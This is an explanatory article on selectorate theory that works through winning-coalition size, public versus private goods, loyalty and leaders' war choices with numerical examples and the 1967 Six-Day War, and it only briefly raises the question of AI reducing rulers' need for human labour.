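# Selectorate theory and how AI shrinks the coalitions leaders must satisfy in war

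## Leaders, selectorates and winning coalitions

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of why leaders choose the policies they do. It assumes that leaders want to stay in office and explains their choices by the number of people whose support they need to do so. A president who has to win tens of millions of votes cannot govern the way a dictator who has to satisfy a dozen generals can. Political scientists have used this difference to explain taxes, corruption, foreign aid and war.

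Rulers have always needed many people to do the work they tax, fight in their armies and staff their offices. The spread of AI raises the new question of whether leaders will go to war differently if machines do these things and they no longer need so many people. Selectorate theory can help answer this only if one distinguishes the need for people's labour from the need for their support. Farmers under a military regime, for example, feed the army but have no say in who commands it. In Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), a talk on the theory, Alastair Smith, one of the theory's developers, advised the aspiring dictator to tax people heavily but not so heavily that they stop working, since the ruler needs their work unless foreign aid brings in the money instead. These workers provide income, but the people who can remove the dictator are mostly others. Anyone who argues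 that AI will shrink the group a leader has to satisfy must therefore explain how a ruler who can do without people's work can also do without their support.

### Where the theory came from

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory out of the study of war. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson had begun by asking what happens to a leader who loses a war. Few scholars of international relations had asked this, because they treated states as the actors and paid less attention to the people who run them. In 1999 the four published "An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace" in the *American Political Science Review*. The democratic peace is the observation that democracies rarely if ever fight one another, although they often fight other governments.

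Scholars at the time mostly explained this either by norms (democratic leaders are used to compromise and expect it of each other) or by institutions that restrain democratic leaders. According to the course notes *Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)*, the four authors objected that norms could not explain why democracies conquered colonies or ran covert operations against fellow democracies, and that the argument from institutions generally just asserted that democratic leaders are more constrained. The 1999 article tried to derive the constraint from something simpler, the leader's wish to keep the job.

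A general version of the model followed in an article by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and the full statement in a long and technical book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The book acknowledges that it gives up detail and precision for a structure simple enough to cover many kinds of politics. The word "selectorate" is older than the theory. Scholars first used the concept to study authoritarian governments, according to *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of how well the theory fits such governments.

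### Residents, selectorate, winning coalition, leader

The theory sorts a country's people into four nested groups. The outermost is the *residents* (N), everyone who lives in the country. The *selectorate* (S) consists of the residents who have a say in choosing the leader and could become supporters the leader needs. The *winning coalition* (W) consists of the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. The innermost group is the leader. N, S and W also stand for the sizes of their groups.

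In a modern mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write, it consists of those whose position lets them aspire to make and break leaders, such as officers of a certain rank or members of the single legal party. In Saudi Arabia it is the royal family, Bueno de Mesquita said in a Harvard talk, Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022). In the same talk he applied the scheme to companies, whose shareholders vote. Even people the current leader ignores benefit from belonging to the selectorate, because they might join a future winning coalition. Residents outside the selectorate have no such chance, though they live under the leader's policies and usually pay for them.

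In the 2002 model, W is a threshold. A challenger takes office only if he draws away enough of the leader's supporters to leave fewer than W and also wins the backing of at least W members of the selectorate. If he fails at either, the leader survives. A leader whose supporters are unhappy can therefore last for years if no rival can assemble a coalition. The model also counts every supporter equally, which keeps the mathematics manageable but is plainly untrue of generals and party bosses.

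Knowing S and W makes the labels "democracy" and "autocracy" less important. *Large-coalition systems*, typically democracies, are governments whose leaders need many supporters. *Small-coalition systems*, typically autocracies, are governments whose leaders need few. But the everyday labels don't show how large W is relative to S. A one-party state that holds elections with a known result may have a selectorate of millions and a winning coalition small enough to meet in one room, while a monarchy may have few people in either group. The size of W relative to S also affects how loyal supporters are.

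### Public goods and private goods

Leaders keep their supporters by providing benefits, which the theory divides by who receives them. *Public goods* go to everyone in the country, whether or not they support the leader. The 2002 article lists national security, the rule of law, protection of property and human rights, and transparency in government. *Private goods* go only to members of the winning coalition. They include money, posts, plunder, a state-granted monopoly, a share of bribes and, during shortages, access to shops that sell imported goods for hard currency.

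Most real policies mix public and private goods. An army that defends the border protects every resident, and the firm that supplies its trucks makes a profit. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, how much of the truck budget counts as a private good depends on whether the government puts the contract up for public bids or gives it to cronies without regard to quality or cost. They take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there made farmers sell their crops to a state board at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered cheap loans, fertilizer, seed and irrigation to keep production up. Paying more for the crops would also have kept production up, but a higher price helps every farmer, including the government's opponents, whereas officials can give cheap fertilizer to some farmers and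 refuse it to others.

War produces both public and private goods. A victory that removes a threat to the country makes all residents safer. If the leader gives a captured mine to a general's family, only that family benefits, though other residents may have funded its capture through taxes or died in the fighting.

### Counting the winning coalition

In a two-party parliamentary system where the candidate with the most votes wins each constituency, the prime minister needs just over half the seats, and each seat takes just over half the votes in that constituency. If there are 100 constituencies with 1,000 voters each, and everyone votes, the selectorate is 100,000 people. The smallest group that can keep the prime minister in office is 501 voters in each of 51 constituencies, or 25,551 people, a little over a quarter of the electorate. Real parties never spread their votes this efficiently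 and usually win many more, but W includes only the voters the leader needs.

Similar arithmetic applies to the American presidency, because a candidate can lose some states completely and win others narrowly. Smith said in his talk at the Carnegie Council that about 35 million votes could be enough to win, at a time when roughly 130 million people voted in a presidential election.

No constitution sets the size of a junta's selectorate (S) or winning coalition (W), so an observer has to infer both from who could in practice remove the ruler. Suppose 150 officers in a country have enough rank to help install or remove a ruler, and the ruling general is safe as long as six of them support him, including the commanders of the capital's garrison, the air force and military intelligence. Then S is 150 and W is 6, whatever the country's population. The conscripts under those six officers count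 toward neither number as long as they follow orders.

North Korea is the theory's standard example of a tiny winning coalition. Smith recalled that when he and Bueno de Mesquita asked about the country under Kim Jong-il, who ruled until 2011, people were arguing over whether seven or eight individuals really mattered. Other estimates go as high as a couple of hundred. Lee (2018), in *Analyzing the political survival prospects of Kim Jong-un's North Korean regime*, sought to identify the selectorate and the winning coalition partly through in-depth interviews with defectors who had been high-ranking members of the regime. If party membership is the test, the selectorate is the ruling Workers' Party, which is vastly larger than either estimate of the winning coalition. The gap between eight and two hundred suggests that outsiders struggle to count a dictator's supporters, and researchers dispute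 how to measure the coalition at all. For many purposes the gap matters little, because two hundred people are still a tiny fraction of a country of some 25 million.

Elections do not guarantee a large coalition either. In 2009 the small city of Bell, California, held a contested election for two council seats. About 9,400 people were registered to vote and 2,285 turned out, each with two votes to divide among six candidates. The third-placed candidate received 472 votes, so 473 votes, equal to about 5 percent of registered voters, were enough to win a seat.

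Writers on war usually use "coalition" to mean a group of states that fight on the same side. *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*, by Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, uses the word in this sense, and its examples include the Korean War of 1950–1953 and the Gulf War of 1991. In selectorate theory, the word never refers to an alliance of states. The American president's winning coalition in 1991 consisted of American voters and did not include the British, French and Saudi governments whose troops joined the campaign. The number of allies a leader has does not determine the size of the leader's winning coalition.

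### Why war is a puzzle

War is costly and both sides know this beforehand, so some settlement should suit both of them better. The fact that leaders sometimes want what a war could win them therefore does not fully explain why they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives an example in which two states can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let the whole prize count as 1, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let c_A and c_B be what the war costs each side. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + c_B. Since both costs are positive, there is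 always a range of settlements between these two points. The result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough or make up the difference with payments. The inefficiency puzzle of war is why two sides fight when they could have agreed on the same outcome in advance and saved the cost.

Fearon himself offers two explanations for why states fail to find or keep such an agreement. First, leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reasons to bluff. Second, they may be unable to trust each other to honour a deal later, for example when one of them is growing stronger and could demand more in a few years. Both explanations treat a state as a single actor that pays for its own wars. Fearon set aside the case in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens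 bear the costs, although he thought it very important in practice. Selectorate theory is relevant to that case because it is about whom a leader answers to for those costs.

A leader who escapes the costs of war can still have reason to settle. If one leader in the $100 example pays nothing for the war, fighting is worth $50 to that leader and still $30 to the rival, so both do better with any split that gives the leader between $51 and $69. The leader can demand more than before, but a deal is still possible. It disappears only if the war also brings the leader something worth more than $20 that no settlement would bring. Plunder does not obviously qualify, because the rival loses whatever the leader takes and would pay something to avoid losing it. A better candidate is a gain at the expense of the leader's own citizens, such as emergency powers or padded war contracts for supporters.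 The rival has no stake in these gains, and peace might not provide them.

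## Why small coalitions are paid in private goods

A leader can buy loyalty with private goods, such as padded contracts, only while few people expect them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a leader who can spend $1,000 on either private goods for her supporters or a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 in private goods, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same. The leader is equally selfish in every case, and only the number of people she has to satisfy changes.

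### The leader's budget

Most governments provide some of both kinds of goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write down what a leader can afford. Without their term for taxes, the budget constraint is

pg + Wz ≤ R

Here R is the government's revenue, g is the quantity of public goods, p is the price of one unit of them, and z is the amount of private goods each supporter receives. A unit of public goods costs p however many people enjoy it, but giving one more dollar to each of the W supporters in the coalition costs W dollars. The size of the coalition therefore acts as the price of private goods.

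The leader keeps what she does not spend, which is R − pg − Wz. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders want first to stay in office and, once that is secure, to control as much of this money as possible. Revenue is fixed here, although in practice some of it depends on citizens' work and some, such as oil income, hardly does.

### What a challenger cannot promise

How much the leader must spend depends on what a rival can offer. In each round of the 2002 model, the leader proposes a package of public and private goods, a challenger proposes another, and the selectorate's members choose between them. The challenger gets nothing if he loses, so he is willing to spend all of R. He offers it to a coalition of W people, which must include at least one of the leader's current supporters for him to win.

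If supporters cared only about the current round, the leader would have to spend all of R too. But they also care about later rounds, and the challenger can't credibly promise to keep them in his coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that every leader likes some members of the selectorate better than others, because of friendship, ideology or anything else, a preference they call affinity. Everyone already knows whom the current leader likes, and her coalition consists of those people, but nobody knows whom the challenger likes until he has taken power. He will then rebuild his coalition from the W people he likes best, whatever he promised beforehand.

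Someone who helps the challenger take office therefore gets one large reward and then has a W/S chance of receiving private goods in the future. That chance is 6 in 150, or 4 percent, in the junta described earlier, and about 26 percent in the parliamentary system with 100 constituencies.

The *loyalty norm* is coalition members' readiness to stay with the leader because a defector may be left out of the next coalition, rather than out of honour or gratitude. It grows stronger as W shrinks relative to S, because a defector is less likely to find a place in the next coalition. A defector who is left out also loses more, since members of a small coalition receive most of their rewards as private goods.

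### A small coalition and a large one

Suppose a government has $800 million a year, a unit of public goods costs $40 million, and the selectorate has 400 members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model a person's satisfaction as √g + √z, where g is the number of units of public goods and z is the private goods that person receives, in millions of dollars. The square roots are a simple way to capture diminishing returns, since quadrupling a reward only doubles its value.

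With a winning coalition of 10, a challenger's best offer is to spend $160 million on four units of public goods and $640 million on private goods, which gives each supporter $64 million. A supporter values this at 2 + 8 = 10. With a winning coalition of 160, the best offer is to spend $640 million on 16 units of public goods and $160 million on private goods, which gives each supporter $1 million. A supporter values this at 4 + 1 = 5. If the challenger kept the small coalition's split, dividing $640 million among 160 supporters would give each $4 million, and they would value the package at only 2 + 2 = 4. The share of spending that goes to public goods rises from a fifth to four fifths only because it costs 16 times as much to give every supporter the same private reward.

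The leader can survive with a smaller offer. Suppose supporters value each year half as much as the year before it, so the whole future counts as much as the present year (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1). Let x be the value of the package the leader gives each supporter every year. In the coalition of 10, staying loyal is worth 2x, with x now and x for the future. Defecting is worth 10 now. In the future, the defector still enjoys public goods, which make up a fifth of the package's value, or 0.2x. He also has a 10 in 400 chance of receiving private goods worth 0.8x, which adds 0.02x. The leader is safe if 2x is at least 10 + 0.22x, so x must be at least 5.62. Because value rises with the square root of spending, she can provide 56 percent of the value with about 32 percent of the money, so she spends $252 million and keeps $548 million.

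In the coalition of 160, defecting is worth 5 now. In the future, the defector keeps public goods worth 0.8x and has a 40 percent chance of private goods worth 0.2x. The leader is safe if 2x is at least 5 + 0.88x, so x must be at least 4.46. That costs her $638 million and leaves her $162 million.

The same calculation works for a court of 10 drawn from only 20 nobles, which is closer to a monarchy:

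| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Leader spends ($ million) | Leader keeps ($ million) | Value to a supporter | Value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 408 | 392 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 400 | 252 | 548 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 160 | 400 | 638 | 162 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The two governments with a coalition of 10 divide their spending in the same proportions, but the king has to spend far more because his nobles have an even chance of a place under the next king. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore conclude that a leader does best in an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Almost anyone could in principle join the coalition, so every member is easy to replace.

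More patient supporters also cost less. If the future counts four times as much to them as the present year, the leader with 10 supporters out of 400 needs to spend only about $47 million. Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it makes them more afraid of losing their place.

These results hold only while W is no more than about half of S. Suppose a challenger needs 300 of the 400 members of the selectorate. The leader can stop him by keeping 101 members loyal, and if he needs 350, she can stop him with 51. Above that halfway point, raising W reduces the number of people she has to satisfy, and the effects on her spending reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare.

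### Who wants a smaller coalition

In the ordinary case, a smaller coalition always benefits the leader and hurts people outside it. Whether members gain from a smaller coalition depends on its current size. Adding members dilutes each one's share of the private goods, but it also weakens the loyalty norm and makes the leader spend more. In the example with a selectorate of 400, the value of membership falls from 5.6 in a coalition of 10 to about 4.3 in a coalition of 60, then rises to 4.5 in a coalition of 200. Members of a very small coalition therefore want to keep others out, while members of a fairly large one would welcome some newcomers.

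If the coalition of 160 falls to 100, even the members who keep their places are slightly worse off, so all of them have reason to resist. Members would gain only if it fell to about 30 or fewer and they stayed in it. A leader who wants to shrink a large coalition therefore cannot count on its members to help unless the cut is drastic and some of them feel sure of keeping their places.

The model does not directly predict how long leaders last, because its leader always matches the challenger's offer and always survives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add the plausible assumption that leftover money helps a leader through a crisis, since she can use it to compensate supporters. Small-coalition leaders should then last longer, which is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's report that democratic leaders keep their jobs on average only about half as long as autocrats. Term limits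 and regular elections probably explain part of that gap, so it is weak evidence for the loyalty norm in particular.

### Supporters grow more secure with time

In the original model, a new leader immediately learns whom she likes and rebuilds her coalition. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2025) make this learning gradual. Supporters try to seem likeable, and the leader assures them all that she likes them until she replaces them. In each period, she has some chance of recognising a supporter she dislikes, and she replaces everyone she recognises.

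Suppose a leader dislikes half of her first supporters, and each period she identifies and removes one in five of the disliked supporters who remain. A supporter's risk of losing his place is then 10 percent in the first period, about 5 percent after five periods and about 2 percent after ten. By then she has removed most of the supporters she dislikes, so anyone still in the coalition can be fairly confident of staying.

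Members of a small coalition risk being removed soon after their leader takes power. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two were out by the end of the year, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. Kim Jong-un ousted his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power.

As a leader becomes more secure in office, she can give her supporters less now, because they expect more years of rewards and so have more to lose if she falls. In the model, she cuts rewards by less than the value of the added security, so she both spends less and becomes harder to remove. The coalition also becomes more willing to suppress a revolt, which gives her less reason to placate everyone else with public goods. Total rewards therefore fall over her time in office, while private goods make up a growing share of them.

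In the original W/S calculation behind the loyalty norm, the incumbent's supporters are completely secure and the challenger's supporters have very little security. With gradual learning, a new leader's supporters are insecure too, so a dictator who has just seized power has a much less loyal coalition than one who has ruled for a decade, even if W and S are the same.

Melnick and colleagues tested the predictions on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They used expert ratings of public-sector corruption to measure private goods, ratings of how equally governments provide services to different political groups to measure public goods, and a rating of freedom of assembly. Coalition size mattered far more than time in office. Moving from a fairly small to a fairly large coalition raised the sum of the three ratings by about a full standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores typically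 vary), while the sum fell by about 13 percent of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth year in office.

It is also less certain. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader at other times, only the declines in freedom of assembly and freedom from torture remained statistically significant. The average leader lasts only about four years, so this comparison has little data on each one, but without it, some of the apparent decline could come from differences between leaders who last and leaders who don't. Government spending on health, education and defence showed no significant decline either, although spending is a poor measure of what citizens receive.

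### Whether public goods buy loyalty

In the explanation so far, supporters weigh public and private goods in the same way. Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that this assumption is wrong. Whether a voter gets a leader's public goods, such as clean air or a safe border, depends on whether the leader wins, not on whom she supports. Public goods therefore give her almost no reason to vote one way or the other, unless her own vote decides the outcome.

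Suppose a voter prefers the challenger's public goods to the leader's, and the difference is worth 1 to her. If she has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the election, her expected gain from voting for the challenger is 0.00001. A favour that she receives only if she backs the leader, and that is worth 0.01 to her, is a thousand times larger than that gain. A leader who has to win over individuals one by one should therefore spend money on such favours.

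Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that supporters choose as if their choice mattered. Most models of voting make the same assumption. Without it, a model allows everyone to vote for a candidate they all detest, because no single voter could change the result by switching. In the appendix to a 2023 draft of *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita note that no individual supporter decides what the coalition does, and then assume that every supporter backs the outcome he or she prefers.

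The assumption is much more realistic for small coalitions than for large ones. If a ruling general needs all six of his backers, any one of them can bring him down, so each has reason to consider everything that would change under a new ruler, including the public goods. A single voter in a country of millions has no such power. The objection is therefore weakest for juntas, which the theory expects to rely on private goods anyway, and strongest for mass democracies, where the theory expects leaders to rely on public goods.

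Arena and Nicoletti conclude that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply that leaders with large coalitions will stay in office by providing public goods. Such leaders may be more likely to provide *club goods*, which many people share but which the provider can withhold from others. For example, clinics are club goods if the government builds them only in districts that voted for it. Each clinic serves thousands of people at once, so it is cheaper than paying them separately, but people in disloyal districts go without.

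Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, two of the theory's developers, have since worked out how such rewards can win elections. In *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011), they consider parties that reward groups of voters according to how strongly each group supports them. If a party promises a clinic to whichever district gives it the most votes, one vote is very unlikely to decide the national election but much more likely to decide which district gets the clinic. They find that influence over who gets the reward tends to dominate voters' choices, and that it can lead a group to support a party whose policies its members dislike. In *Motivating political support with group-based rewards* (2019), they apply similar reasoning to supporters who contribute effort or money, and work out when a contest between groups draws more from them than a fixed promise to each group. In both cases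 the reward works because the party can withhold it, as Arena and Nicoletti's argument requires.

However, some evidence suggests that leaders with large coalitions don't mainly provide club goods to their own voters. In the data of Melnick and colleagues, larger coalitions go with a higher score for public goods, which measures how equally people of different political groups get public services. The score may rise for reasons other than the one in the model, though. Many people vote for the government they want even though they know that one vote won't decide anything, and courts may stop a government from punishing districts that voted against it.

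If Arena and Nicoletti are right, much of the theory still stands. Private goods still become more expensive as the coalition grows, so a leader can afford to make supporters rich only if there are few of them. The loyalty norm also survives, because it depends on supporters' fear of losing rewards that a new leader could withhold. Arena and Nicoletti want to keep the size of the winning coalition at the centre of a revised theory. But the theory would no longer imply that a leader who needs many supporters will look after the whole country, because she may look after only the half that votes for her.

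The difference matters for war because national security is a public good. If voters reward leaders for providing it, a leader with a large coalition has reason to avoid wars that make the country less safe. If voters mainly respond to club goods, she could gain support from a costly war that brings contracts and jobs to loyal districts. Arena and Nicoletti therefore deny that the theory's core assumptions lead unambiguously to the democratic peace, which the theory was first meant to explain.

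## How coalition size affects which wars leaders start and how hard they fight

Selectorate theory's predictions about war rest on the assumptions that victory is a public good and that supporters reward a leader for winning even though they would enjoy the victory anyway. Arena and Nicoletti's objection to public goods applies here too, but suppose for now that the assumptions hold. A leader at war then has to decide how much to spend on winning (the *war effort*) instead of on rewards for supporters. How much each supporter gives up depends on how many people would otherwise have shared the money.

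### When supporters prefer victory to money

Suppose a leader has an unspent sum R. She can put it all into the war and win, or divide it among her W supporters and lose. If winning rather than losing is worth v to each supporter, they prefer the war effort when v is greater than R/W, the share each would otherwise get.

Let R be $10 billion and v be $2,000. In a coalition of 10 million people, each supporter's share is $1,000, so they would rather win. In a coalition of one million, the share is $10,000, so they would rather lose the war and take the money. At five million, the share equals v and supporters are indifferent. Victory is worth the same to each supporter in either coalition, but each member of the smaller one gives up ten times as much money for it.

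War also harms supporters in other ways, such as shortages or bombing. If they suffer this harm whether or not the leader tries to win, it doesn't affect the leader's choice. If giving up would spare them $500 worth of harm, victory has to be worth more than R/W + 500, and the break-even coalition rises to about 6.7 million. If a strong effort would spare them that harm by making the enemy stop sooner, victory has to be worth only R/W − 500, and the break-even coalition falls to four million. In every case, a larger coalition makes the effort more likely.

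By the same rule, a leader with a large coalition has little reason to keep spending on a war that more money is unlikely to win. Suppose the $10 billion would only raise the chance of victory from 40 to 70 percent. The effort would then be worth 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 to each supporter, which is less than the $1,000 share in the coalition of 10 million. Supporters would prefer the effort only if the coalition had at least about 17 million members.

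### Israel and Egypt in 1967

In the book Smith presented in his Carnegie Council talk, he and Bueno de Mesquita apply this rule to the Six-Day War of June 1967. Egypt, Syria and Jordan had 360,000 soldiers to Israel's 75,000 and accounted for 61 percent of the two sides' combined military spending, yet Israel won in less than a week.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate what extra effort would have cost each Israeli supporter. They assume that the government could have diverted 10 percent of its $381 million military budget to private rewards and that it needed the support of a quarter of Israel's 2.6 million people. That makes about $59 for each of 650,000 supporters. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, depended on a small group of generals. For Egypt, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that 30 percent of a $500 million military budget was available for 1,000 supporters, or $150,000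 each.

The percentages are guesses, but the gap is so large that they matter little. If Egypt could also have diverted only 10 percent, each supporter would still have given up $50,000. The experts whom Bueno de Mesquita and Smith surveyed put Nasser's coalition at between 8 and 65 people, which would make the amount per supporter much larger. Even in a coalition of 100,000, each supporter would have given up $1,500, about 25 times the Israeli figure.

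The calculation does not measure v, however. Many Israelis believed their country's survival was at stake, while Egypt mainly risked losing territory, so Israelis would have had more reason to try hard even if the two coalitions had been the same size. Israel also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in the first hours, which left Nasser little time to decide how much to spend. For both reasons, the war is a poor test of the rule, although it illustrates the rule well.

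A small-coalition leader may also keep her most loyal units away from the front, because she needs them in the capital to protect her from rivals. Her officers may turn on her if she cuts their rewards to pay for the war. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that elite units in autocracies exist more to crush domestic opposition than to fight foreign enemies. In February 1982, for example, the Syrian president Hafez al-Assad sent about 12,000 soldiers to besiege the city of Hama after an uprising by the Muslim Brotherhood.

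Ordinary soldiers matter less to a leader who depends on a small coalition. Israeli soldiers' families could vote against a government that wasted the soldiers' lives, whereas Egyptian conscripts and their families had no say in whether Nasser stayed in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith see this difference in the two armies' equipment. Israel paid for heavy armour to protect its crews, while Egypt bought lightly armoured tanks and troop carriers and spent more on keeping senior officers loyal.

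Small-coalition leaders have reason to fight hard when they and their supporters would lose everything if defeated. In the rule, v is then very large for each supporter. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that Nazi Germany, for example, moved to a full war economy only when Hitler and his associates saw that their own survival was at risk. Some economic historians think Germany mobilised much earlier, but the exception still follows from the theory.

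### How a leader divides her budget

Real leaders rarely choose between spending everything on a war and spending nothing on it. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, let the leader divide her budget between the war effort and other goods. Their model covers disputes of all kinds, from threats to wars, and its measure of effort includes diplomacy. The budget constraint is the one from the previous section with effort, m, added:

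pg + Wz + m ≤ R

A supporter values the leader's policies at √g + ρ√z + √m, where ρ is the chance that he is still in the coalition when the leader hands out private goods. Only the private goods term is multiplied by ρ, because public goods and the outcome of the dispute reach him even if she drops him. As in Melnick and colleagues' model, the leader gradually learns which supporters she dislikes and replaces them, so ρ rises with her time in office.

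The leader does best when the last dollar she spends on each item adds the same amount to a supporter's satisfaction. That dollar adds 1/(2√m) if it goes to effort, 1/(2p√g) if it goes to public goods and ρ/(2W√z) if it goes to private goods. Setting the three equal gives g = m/p² and z = ρ²m/W². Total spending is then m/p + ρ²m/W + m, which has to equal R, so

m = RpW / (pW + W + pρ²)

The table shows how a leader divides a budget of 100 when p is 1. W measures the coalition's size in units rather than individual people, so if one unit stands for a million people, a W of 0.1 stands for 100,000.

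| Coalition size (W) | Supporter's chance of staying (ρ) | War effort | Public goods | Private goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 1.2 |

When supporters are secure, making the coalition a hundred times larger raises the war effort from about 8 to about 48 percent of the budget. The share can't rise above 50 percent in this example because public goods are as valuable as the war effort and cost the same.

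The last two rows cover a new leader, whose supporters have only an even chance of keeping their places. Private goods win less loyalty because a supporter may never receive them. The new small-coalition leader therefore puts 22 percent of her budget into the war, almost three times as much as she will once her supporters are secure. The large-coalition leader's effort barely changes, because she spends little on private goods in either case.

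These figures are shares of the budget, but the outcome of a war depends on the amount spent. An established autocrat with a budget of 1,000 would spend 83 on the war, while a democratic leader with a budget of 100 would spend only about 48. The model predicts that the democratic leader spends a larger share of what she has. It also assumes, for simplicity, that supporters consider only the present period and that the leader spends her entire budget on staying in office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith test the model's implications for who starts disputes and who becomes a target, but not its implications for effort.

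### Why large-coalition leaders want better odds

A lost war makes everyone in the country worse off, including the leader's supporters, but a leader with a small coalition can afford to compensate them. In the previous section's example with a selectorate of 400, the leader with 10 supporters kept $548 million for herself, enough to give each supporter about $55 million more after a defeat. The leader with 160 supporters kept $162 million, or about $1 million for each. The second leader is therefore more likely to lose her job after a defeat, so she has more reason to avoid a war she might lose.

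Suppose that both leaders have a 90 percent chance of staying in office if they settle a dispute peacefully and are certain to stay if they win a war. After a defeat, the small-coalition leader has an 85 percent chance of staying and the large-coalition leader has a 40 percent chance. If they care only about keeping their jobs, the large-coalition leader should fight only when her chance of winning, q, satisfies

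q + 0.4(1 − q) ≥ 0.9

The large-coalition leader therefore needs at least an 83 percent chance of victory. The small-coalition leader needs only 33 percent, because her chance of keeping office after a defeat is 0.85 rather than 0.4. If she were as safe after a defeat as after a settlement, she could fight at any odds.

Democracies can satisfy this condition by attacking weak opponents. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that the United States readily fought Grenada, Panama and the Dominican Republic but negotiated with the Soviet Union, and that many democracies conquered colonies. The theory also predicts that large-coalition leaders will be less selective about disputes that fall short of war, presumably because a leader can drop a threat before it does her much harm.

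The same difference appears in advice to leaders. Caspar Weinberger, the American secretary of defense, said in 1984 that the United States should send troops into combat abroad only for vital interests, with clear objectives, enough forces to win, and reasonable assurance of public support. Sun Tzu, who advised a Chinese king about 2,500 years ago, recommended fighting a fast campaign without a second levy of troops and giving captured goods to the soldiers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think each gave the right advice for his kind of ruler, because a leader like Weinberger's must win once she has started a war, while one like Sun Tzu's can try for a quick victory and go home if it fails.

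But the United States had not followed Weinberger's rules in the Vietnam War, which ended less than a decade before he wrote them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as wars that proved harder than American leaders expected. This may be true, but anyone can say the same of any democracy's long war. Researchers can test the prediction only if they estimate each side's odds of winning from what leaders could have known before the fighting started.

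### When a leader can fight for her own reasons

Leaders may want a war for reasons that their supporters don't share. A leader may be more hawkish than they are, for example, or care more about a particular piece of territory. Valenzuela Correa and Smith call the leader's own expected gain from a dispute Ω and the value of holding office Ψ. If an opportunity for a dispute arises, she takes it when

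Ω ≥ Ψ × (chance of staying in office without the dispute − chance of staying with it)

Her own gain has to make up for any extra risk to her job. The risk depends partly on her margin of safety, which is how much better off her supporters expect to be if they keep her than if they depose her. The margin includes the *cost of removal*, which is what supporters lose or risk by deposing her. The margin grows if her policies improve or if removing her becomes more dangerous, and it shrinks if a new leader would offer supporters more.

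Luck also matters, because supporters judge a leader partly by events she doesn't fully control, such as recessions and scandals. A dispute adds to this luck by making both triumphs and disasters more likely, even if it leaves supporters no worse off on average. A leader who is already ahead gains little from a triumph but could lose office after a disaster.

In the model, luck follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that ordinary luck has a standard deviation of 1, that the dispute adds luck of the same size and that holding office is worth 100 to the leader. If the dispute doesn't change her average margin, her choices look like this:

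| Margin of safety | Chance of staying without a dispute | Chance of staying with a dispute | Private gain she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 55.6% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 1.6 |

A leader with a margin of 3 needs only a fifth as much private gain to start a dispute as a leader with a margin of 1. A leader with a negative margin expects to lose office, so she may gamble on a war because the added randomness raises her chance of staying.

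Valenzuela Correa and Smith predict that autocrats will start more disputes as they become more secure. In the table, however, the private gain a leader needs to start a dispute rises with her margin, peaks at a margin of about 1.2 and then falls. A barely secure autocrat who becomes moderately secure should therefore grow more cautious, because she has more to lose. The prediction holds if autocrats start out fairly secure or end up very secure.

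The margin can grow a great deal in small coalitions. With the figures used above for the war effort, a leader's peacetime policies in a coalition of 0.1 are worth 18.7 to a supporter who has an even chance of staying, and 33.2 to one who is sure of staying. In a coalition of 10, the same change raises their value only from 10.1 to 10.5. A democratic leader who has been in office for ten years is therefore hardly safer than a new one, and has about as much to fear from a failed war.

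An approaching election makes a democratic leader easier to remove, which reduces her margin. This doesn't necessarily make her more cautious, because a smaller margin can raise or lower the private gain she needs, depending on how popular she was to begin with (see the table).

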